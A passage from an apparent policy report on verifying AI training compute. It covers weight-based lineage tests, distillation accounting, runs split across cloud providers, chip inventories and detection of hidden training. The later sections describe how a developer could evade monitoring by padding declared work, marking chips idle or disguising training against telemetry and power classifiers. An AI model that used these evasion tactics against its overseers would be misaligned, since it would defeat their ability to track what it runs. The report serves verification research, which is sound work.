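Job 2 of the example doubles the computation behind the model, so it would easily count. The provision for several jobs matters because, if a run were recorded as 100 one-day jobs, each job from day 8 onwards would add less than 15% to the total so far. The proposal's weakness is that computation is a poor guide to what fine-tuning achieves. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a model's results using only 0.1 to 1% as much computation as its pre-training.

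### When the record gives no parent

A hash identifies a parent only if nobody has changed the weights in between. If the developer rounds them to fewer bits or removes some of them, the hash no longer matches. The developer can log the conversion as a separate small job, which the verifier can repeat with little compute. If the developer doesn't log it, the verifier has to check whether the weights are similar enough to suggest that one model came from the other.

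*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test for whether models share an ancestor, which needs no training data. Each block in a modern language model reads its input through one matrix and writes a correction to it through another. The product of the two matrices has a pattern along its diagonal that appears in every trained model of this type. The test subtracts this pattern and compares what remains, block by block. Models with a common ancestor score close to 1, and independently trained models score close to 0.

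In trials on language models of about 30 million weights, every descendant that had been fine-tuned, pruned or converted to fewer bits scored higher than every unrelated model. The test also correctly sorted ten public models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA-2, three of which were real descendants. It works only if both models have the same number of blocks and the same width.

The score is the same in both directions, so it can show that two checkpoints are related but not which came first. In the four-job example, it should link the final checkpoints of jobs 2 and 3, but the verifier would need dates or a log to put them in order. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) instead checks whether the changes in a model's weights are consistent with the changes in its knowledge, which could help test whether the model descends from its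 claimed parent.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that tries to identify a model's parent. It samples 100 to 300 MB of the model's weights and compares them with a database of 37 base models. On 13 public models with documented parents, it ranked the right parent first every time, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so it gives no answer when the evidence is weak.

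That policy would suit a regulator, but it leaves gaps. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers, because the layers no longer lined up. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim it can withstand a determined effort to disguise a model. A match is therefore a good reason for a verifier to demand a missing parent entry, but the absence of a match doesn't prove that a job started from scratch.

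### Parallel jobs that end in one model

A developer may train several copies of a model on different data and then average their weights. Suppose the example run proceeds normally for 60 days, using 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then makes two copies, trains each on 5,000 chips for the remaining 40 days, and averages them. Each branch adds 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing its inherited total to 2.76 × 10^25.

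Adding the two totals would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the first 60 days would count twice. The rule for a model with several parents has to be

total = the FLOP of every job in the lineage, each job counted once,

which gives 3.5 × 10^25. Petrie and Aarne's session logs already follow this rule.

When the final model is a weighted average of several parent models, a sample of its weights is the same average of the parents' samples, so the proportions can be calculated from the samples. Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on Monarch-7B, a public model whose creator had combined three others in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

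The calculation works only if the verifier can name the candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent off the list, the tool spread the credit among older ancestors. A developer's private branches won't be in any public database, so the verifier would have to get them from the transcript. The verifier could then repeat the averaging and compare the result. The legal question is settled in the EU, where the computation behind merged weights counts.

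A branch that the developer abandons leaves no trace in the final weights, so it can count as part of the run only by legal definition. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that it should count, because excluding abandoned branches lets developers omit a substantial part of the work. They have a point, since a developer may learn from a failed branch which data to use in the successful one. If the record lists abandoned branches separately, a verifier can apply the law whether or not the law counts them.

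### Data written by another model

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's output without inheriting its weights. Thakur and Khoury's test correctly gives distilled students scores close to zero, because they started from their own random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method based on comparing weights can detect distillation. The student would also legitimately pass Shavit's seed test.

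A verifier can still link the student to its teacher if the teacher's chips sign a hash of everything they generate and the student's transcript contains hashes of its training data, since the two sets of hashes can be matched. Shavit notes that firmware could also record the weights on chips running a finished model, and these snapshots could help identify the teacher. But proof that the teacher generated the data doesn't settle whether the teacher's own training should count, which is a legal question.

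Declaring token generation and training as separate jobs greatly changes the compute counted for a run. Suppose a student with 100 billion weights trains on 8 trillion tokens, all generated by the example model, which has 400 billion weights. Training the student takes 6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, or 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
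|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and generating the tokens | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Both, and the teacher's training | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The student's training, multiplied by ten | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The second row follows the European Commission's approach to private synthetic data. The third follows Casper and colleagues, who want to count everything the developer spent to reach the final system. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which DeepSeek partly distilled V3.

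The last row uses the upper end of an adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for models built from other models. To apply it, the verifier needs to know only that the developer used distillation, not how the teacher was trained. But the factor of ten is a maximum. In the experiment Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best distilled models saved 60% of the computation, a factor of 2.5, which would put the student at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the recorded work is more accurate wherever the record exists.

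### Reinforcement learning as a separate job

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a pre-trained checkpoint, so the weights usually show that the two jobs are connected. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, the official assistant versions of public models scored lowest among the true descendants, but the tool still gave each at least a 94% probability of descending from the right parent. Under inheritance, the reinforcement-learning job's total includes all the pre-training compute, as California's law also requires.

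The harder part is generating attempts. This work can run on other chips under another job name, and from the outside it looks like a model answering customers' questions. A snapshot from one of those chips would contain a shard of the model in training, which would connect the two jobs. It wouldn't show whether the answers went back into training or to customers, so the verifier would again need to match hashes of the data. Lawmakers then have to decide whether attempts the developer discarded count.

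Developers can also use an old system to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos describe "kickstarting", in which trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent that may eventually outperform them. If the new agent starts from its own random weights, its state doesn't reveal its teachers, and the case is the same as distillation.

### An open model with no attested total

The developer may start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The verifier can easily identify this parent by downloading the published file and comparing its hash with the one in the developer's opening entry. But the parent's total may be unknown, and the verifier may not be able to trace its lineage any further. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent.

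Casper and colleagues would leave the computation behind free, openly available models out of the count. They argue that records of this computation are often inconsistent, and that anyone can already obtain those models' capabilities without effort. They suggest still counting it when the same developer released the model shortly before, for example within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-trained model and continue training it with the count back at zero. They also treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners couldn't reset the count by passing open checkpoints between them.

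Suppose a company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to Llama 3 405B, which Meta planned to train with 3.8 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count only the company's own work, while full inheritance gives 4.3 × 10^25. The lower figure fairly measures the company's contribution but is a poor guide to what the model can do. A sound record would therefore include an estimate for the parent, marked as unattested and kept separate from the company's own FLOP. Entering zero for the parent would leave most of the model's training compute out of the record, and the totals for later jobs built on it would repeat the error.

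### Work divided among cloud providers

Banks have to report large transactions, so some criminals split a payment into smaller ones to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, warned that a customer might split a training run among cloud providers in the same way. According to the paper, the problem is fairly simple within one company, which can see the customer's use of all its data centres. Several providers would have to combine their records, but they have commercial and legal reasons not to share customer information.

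In the four-job example, each job might run at a different provider. Each provider would see a customer rent 10,000 chips for 25 days and use 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, with no sign that the same model had already been trained elsewhere.

For this reason, the paper recommends that providers measure a customer's rate of computation as well as the total. Suppose providers had to report any customer who could reach 10^25 FLOP within 90 days. At 40% of peak, that would take about 3,200 chips, so all four providers would report the customer within the first day. But they would also report many customers who rented that many chips to train several small models.

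The rate is less informative if the four providers work at the same time, because each then sees only 2,500 chips. But parts of a run that train simultaneously have to exchange results, and providers already meter the data entering and leaving their clusters. A customer training a standalone model would not normally send a steady stream of data to another provider's data centre.

The paper also proposed a secure way for providers to exchange information without revealing customers' business, and called for reliable links between cloud accounts and the people or companies behind them. In a simple version of the exchange, each provider could send a regulator two hashes from the job record, one of the checkpoint the job loaded at the start and one of the checkpoint it saved at the end. If a hash from one provider matched a hash from another, the regulator would know that the two jobs belonged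 to one lineage, and would learn nothing else about the model.

It also argued that if a government sets its threshold slightly above today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a customer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few companies can supply that many chips. This argument is strongest for runs far above the threshold. A run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would need only four providers to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 at each one, and the EU has kept that figure while models have grown.

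President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, ending its plan for cloud companies to report their foreign customers' largest runs. The EU guidelines and California's law, both from 2025, make the developer responsible for counting compute instead, so renting from four providers doesn't change the legal total. Petrie and Aarne's session logs, also from 2025, would pass the count along with the weights from one provider to the next, but they need hardware that nobody sells yet. For now, a regulator who doubts a developer's figure needs records from every provider the developer used.

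### Joining too much

Lineage rules can also have the opposite problem, treating separate products as one run. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. If a rule treated all models with a shared ancestor as one run, a student's work adjusting one of them on a single GPU would count as part of the same run as Meta's training.

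Adding the totals of related models can also overcount the computation. If a company makes ten products from the example model, each with 1% of extra training, each product has an inherited total of 3.49 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding those totals gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold. The chips performed only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because the pre-training happened once.

Tests on the weights have the same weakness. Two of the ten products would score as relatives in Thakur and Khoury's test although neither descends from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a single fine-tuned model could match two versions of the open model Mistral 7B, because the versions are closely related. Their tool reports a tie in such cases.

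Casper and colleagues acknowledge that separate rules for near-identical models would often be redundant. They suggest that governments might regulate developers or "model families" instead, but leave open how to do this. The job record can help by separately storing the inherited total, the FLOP that each job added and the company responsible. The record for the student's model would then show Meta's total as inherited and a tiny addition by the student, far below both the proposed 15% threshold and the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines. Job 2 of the example would show an addition of 100% by the same company that ran job 1.

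## How could a verifier know that no job is missing from the record?

A job record can prove that declared work took place, but it can't show that the developer did nothing else. The developer of the example run could hand over an accurate record of that run, with every checkpoint hashed and every FLOP accounted for, while training a second model on another 10,000 chips without recording it.

The verifier needs compute accounting to rule out an undeclared second run. Compute accounting compares the declared jobs with all the work the developer's chips could have done, so the verifier can't know that the record of jobs is complete unless the inventory of chips is complete. Shavit's random inspections also depend on that inventory.

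Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks whether a state's declarations are correct and, separately, whether they are complete. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues expand this into four things to establish about AI:

- The declared jobs took place as described.
- The declared jobs obey the rules.
- The declared clusters did no large undeclared job.
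- The developer has no large undeclared cluster.

Checkpoints, transcripts and signed totals provide evidence about declared jobs but little about undeclared ones. A developer who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, and might also split a forbidden run between spare hours on declared chips and a small hidden cluster, so that neither part looks large. One remedy in the paper is to set each check's limit at half the size of the forbidden run. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, each check would have to catch anything above 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

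### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to build the chip inventory. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately, but only if governments let them in. Chips could also attest their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This would require new chips or an added processor, and anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

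Both methods have to begin at the factory, because a verifier can't tell that a chip is missing if it was never in the inventory. The paper recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, but a developer could spread a covert run over many sites of about 5,000 chips each, and those sites would be hard to find.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips each time instead of all of them. If a developer moved 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips to a hidden site, a check of 300 random serial numbers would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. At the example's speed, those 1,000 chips could perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough to exceed the EU's threshold.

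People are another source of evidence. A hidden cluster needs builders, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, and accountants, and large AI projects employ hundreds of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a whistleblower programme in which the developer would regularly send relevant employees to an office the verifier controls, so that a visit alone wouldn't mark anyone as an informant. Employees could check the declarations about their own work there, and an engineer who had helped train an undeclared model could report that it was missing. This wouldn't require new technology, but it would fail if the developer confined the secret to a few loyal people.

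### Compute accounting

With an inventory, the verifier can do the sum at the centre of compute accounting:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours that the declared jobs needed.

The remainder must be too small for a forbidden run. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and the example run used 24 million. The table shows how small the remainder must be to rule out runs of different sizes, assuming the hidden run also reaches 40% of peak.

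| Run to rule out | Chip-hours it needs | Share of the fleet's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 0.7 million | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 6.9 million | 0.8% |
| 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the example run | 24 million | 2.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP, the California and New York threshold | 69 million | 7.9% |

A verifier enforcing the draft treaty would therefore have to account for all but about one in every 1,260 chip-hours. The same unexplained share is also more dangerous in a larger fleet. An unexplained 1% of 100,000 chips is enough to exceed the EU's threshold, while 1% of 10,000 chips is not.

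Chip-hours available are fairly easy to measure. The verifier could put an electricity meter on each server's power supply and use cameras or seals to detect tampering. It is harder to work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed. The verifier first establishes how many operations each job required, by analysing its code or repeating part of it. It then divides by the chips' speed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

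For the example run, this gives 3.46 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4), or 24 million chip-hours, which matches the time the chips were in use.

### Faster chips and duplicated work

The result depends on an assumed utilisation, which a developer can exploit. If the verifier assumes 40% but the developer has found a way to reach 50%, the declared run needs only 19.2 million chip-hours. The verifier would attribute the remaining 4.8 million chip-hours to the declared run, but the developer could use them for 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work.

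The verifier could assume 50% utilisation instead. An honest developer that achieved only 40% could then explain 19.2 million of its 24 million hours and would appear to be hiding the remaining fifth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90% depending on the work and the hardware, so no single figure would be fair to everyone. It suggests using the best rate that developers achieve in practice on similar jobs and helping slower developers to reach it, possibly with compensation. That help would mean passing technical knowledge to a rival.

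Measuring power could reduce the guesswork, since a chip that does more work usually draws more electricity. But the energy per operation changes with the number format, clock speed and temperature, so one power reading may fit several kinds of work. The paper gives an example with two servers. The first could have performed 100 operations on job A or 200 on job B, and the second 200 on job A or 100 on job B. If the servers performed 400 operations in total, the developer could declare only 200 by claiming the smaller figure for each. The verifier could counter this by rejecting claims that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently.

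A developer can also count the same work more than once. Suppose it evaluates a model in 2 million chip-hours and declares the evaluation four times. The three extra declarations hide 6 million chip-hours, enough for another 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each entry would pass if the verifier reran it, because the result is genuine, so the verifier has to compare jobs with one another and limit how many near-copies it accepts.

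Padding is harder to detect. The developer can submit a program with calculations that never affect the output, declare them all, and skip them on the real chips. Compilers and AI models that read code might find the unused calculations, though the paper describes padding as the hardest form of inflated work to counter. A developer might also predict a large model's answers with less computation and declare that the large model produced them. To catch that, the verifier could ask for the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

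Compute accounting and transcript checks support each other. Forging a convincing transcript may take a lot of computation, and a developer whose chip-hours are nearly all accounted for has little left for a forgery. But the verifier has to trust the transcripts to account for those hours, so an error in one check can weaken the other.

### Positive and negative claims

A verifier can confirm a positive claim, such as "this chip did that job", with a matching snapshot or receipt from that one chip, without knowing how many other chips exist. A customer who suspects that a provider is substituting a cheaper model needs only positive evidence about their own requests.

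"No chip did a forbidden job" is a negative claim about every chip-hour in the inventory. Some negative claims are easier to establish because they concern what the hardware can do. For example, a verifier can use the inventory alone to check a limit on how many chips a company may own, because it doesn't matter what the chips did.

The claim that certain chips lack the links to join a large run is also about the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on links as especially promising. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. They can answer users' requests in text, which is small enough to send over the slow connection, but they can't efficiently exchange training results with other groups. At the example's computing speed, one group would need more than six years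 to perform 10^25 FLOP.

A cap of 1 Gbit/s would fall between the traffic from answering requests and the traffic from the example training run. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for data centres answering requests, 128 chips would send about 0.4 Gbit/s. The four-site version of that run needed about 10 Gbit/s per site with Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers. A run that trained a smaller model could still fit under the cap.

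If the cap held, the accounting would be much easier. Suppose 90,000 of the fleet's 100,000 chips were in such groups. The verifier could set those chips aside without seeing their job records, and would need to explain the hours of only the other 10,000. Even if 6% of those hours remained unexplained for a year, they would amount to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the EU's threshold.

### A log of every GPU-hour

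AI companies could reduce the risk of omissions by keeping a record that covers the whole fleet. Dean and Larsen proposed such a record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), so that companies could show they had moved computing power away from research that makes models more capable and towards other uses, such as serving customers.

Each row in the log describes one workload, with its GPU type, time window, GPU-hours used, and the person or account responsible. Rows for research jobs also list the code and datasets. Rows for answers to customers identify the model and show whether the company later trained on those answers. The log also needs an estimate of idle time, including spare servers, downtime and new racks that haven't started work.

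Each research entry also links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it, if any. If a coding agent launches a training job, the job should appear in the log with a link back to the agent. A link to a job missing from the log would be direct evidence of an omission. But a job that a person started by hand, and that started nothing else, could be left out without leaving a broken link.

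Checking total GPU-hours can reveal missing jobs that the links don't. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs has 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks, the reporting period that Dean and Larsen suggest. If the log must add up to that figure, a developer who deletes a job has to replace it with a false entry, such as idle time or extra time serving customers, which an auditor can investigate. Chips could also help prevent deletion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each chip keep a secure count of the job certificates it has signed, so that a developer who withheld one would hand over fewer than the chip had counted.

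An obvious way to hide a job is to report the chips running it as idle. In an illustrative disclosure from Dean and Larsen, 7% of the company's compute is idle. For the 100,000-chip fleet, this would be 7,000 chips, which could perform 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An auditor would need power readings or another physical check to confirm that those chips were idle.

The company would publish the share of compute in each category, and an outside auditor would verify it. The report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, but acknowledge that executives might lie or that staff might conspire without their knowledge. They also worry about research on outside computers and capabilities work labeled as something else, both of which can distort the figures without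 anyone intending to deceive.

They consider the basic log too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. With additional auditing measures, they estimate that the error could be limited to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. That is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate. If it meant that 6% of the fleet's chip-hours went unexplained for a year, the missing work could be

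100,000 chips × 0.06 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 365 days × 86,400 s/day ≈ 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about twice the example run and more than seven times the EU's threshold. It is below California's threshold, but a hidden run that reached 53% of peak would exceed that too. An error of 6% may be small enough to show that a company has cut its research from two-thirds of its compute to one-fifth, the sort of change Dean and Larsen have in mind, but it is far too large to show that the company didn't train one particular model.

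Frequent reports wouldn't solve this if the same error recurred. In a two-week reporting period, 6% of the fleet could perform only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but those 6,000 chips could complete the example run in 167 days, or about a dozen reports. A verifier would have to add up the unexplained hours across reports and limit the total.

Poor records or slow software could also leave an unexplained remainder, so finding one doesn't prove a violation. The verifier could ask for an explanation, then inspect more chips or interview more staff, though it would need some idea of where to look. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer pause its clusters.

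### Signs of undeclared training

A job missing from the log still uses power, memory and data links, and that use may reveal it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary GPU readings can distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these reveals the model or its data.

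They collected about 1,400 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from laptops to data-centre servers. The runs included training, answering requests, scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier that combined the votes of 400 decision trees was 98.2% accurate at telling training from everything else. It caught 98.9% of training but wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips that did no training would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. A verifier could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

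Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade their own classifier. They mixed training with other work, slowed the chips down, and imitated mining or scientific calculations. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs missed some of these disguises completely, but retraining it on disguised examples made it much better, even against disguises it hadn't seen. The retrained classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training on servers with several GPUs, where the traffic between chips gave further evidence.

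The hardest test gave the attacker a copy of the classifier. The attacker could then train until the classifier's estimated probability of training approached 30%, switch to something else, and resume when the estimate fell. Such methods escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the classifier was trained on some of them, it still caught only 43 to 87% of the others. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret.

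The experiments used 117 GPU-hours in total and no more than eight GPUs at once, so they are weak evidence about clusters of 10,000 GPUs. The method also works only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring a customer can collect them from its own machines, but a developer that owns the machines could forge them unless the chips protected and signed the readings, which would require additional security hardware.

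A meter outside the developer's control avoids that problem. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in a whole facility's electricity use. Chips in a large run calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second in the runs the researchers modelled. The timing of the cycle drifts when a chip overheats or a link slows down. Their program tracks these changes with a technique that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers adapted to search for gravitational waves.

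When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

Of the eight ways of hiding that Kimpson and colleagues tested, only one seriously weakened the method. In it, the operator varies the amount of work between updates so much that the rhythm breaks up. The strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still detected 87% of these runs within a day. In tests, a model with 30 million weights also needed 93% and 267% more compute to learn as much under the two most effective versions.

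If the 93% penalty also applied to the example run, hiding it would take about 46 million chip-hours (5.3% of the fleet's annual total) instead of 24 million. The gap in the compute accounts would be larger but could still fall within a 6% error.

These detection rates come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of how a data centre uses power when answering requests. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the cycle. The example run might also go undetected because it updates its weights every 9.6 seconds, or about 0.1 times a second, while the program searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. The verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would have to analyse the signal in longer segments.

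Both methods work best where the developer has declared that no training is taking place. If the developer has logged only customer requests for a building, a training signal there means the log is probably wrong. Even then, large batches of requests or a GPU's own power controls can produce a similar rhythm. If the log includes a permitted training run, a second signal is much harder to interpret.

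Neither method identifies the model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels a chip's activity as training or not, without connecting it to a particular run. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier would need a separate measurement of total energy use to work out which run a signal belongs to and how large that run is. Even that measurement sets only a loose limit on the work done when the operator is trying to hide it. A verifier who found a suspicious signal would still need a weight snapshot from one of the chips and a matching transcript to learn which job was missing.
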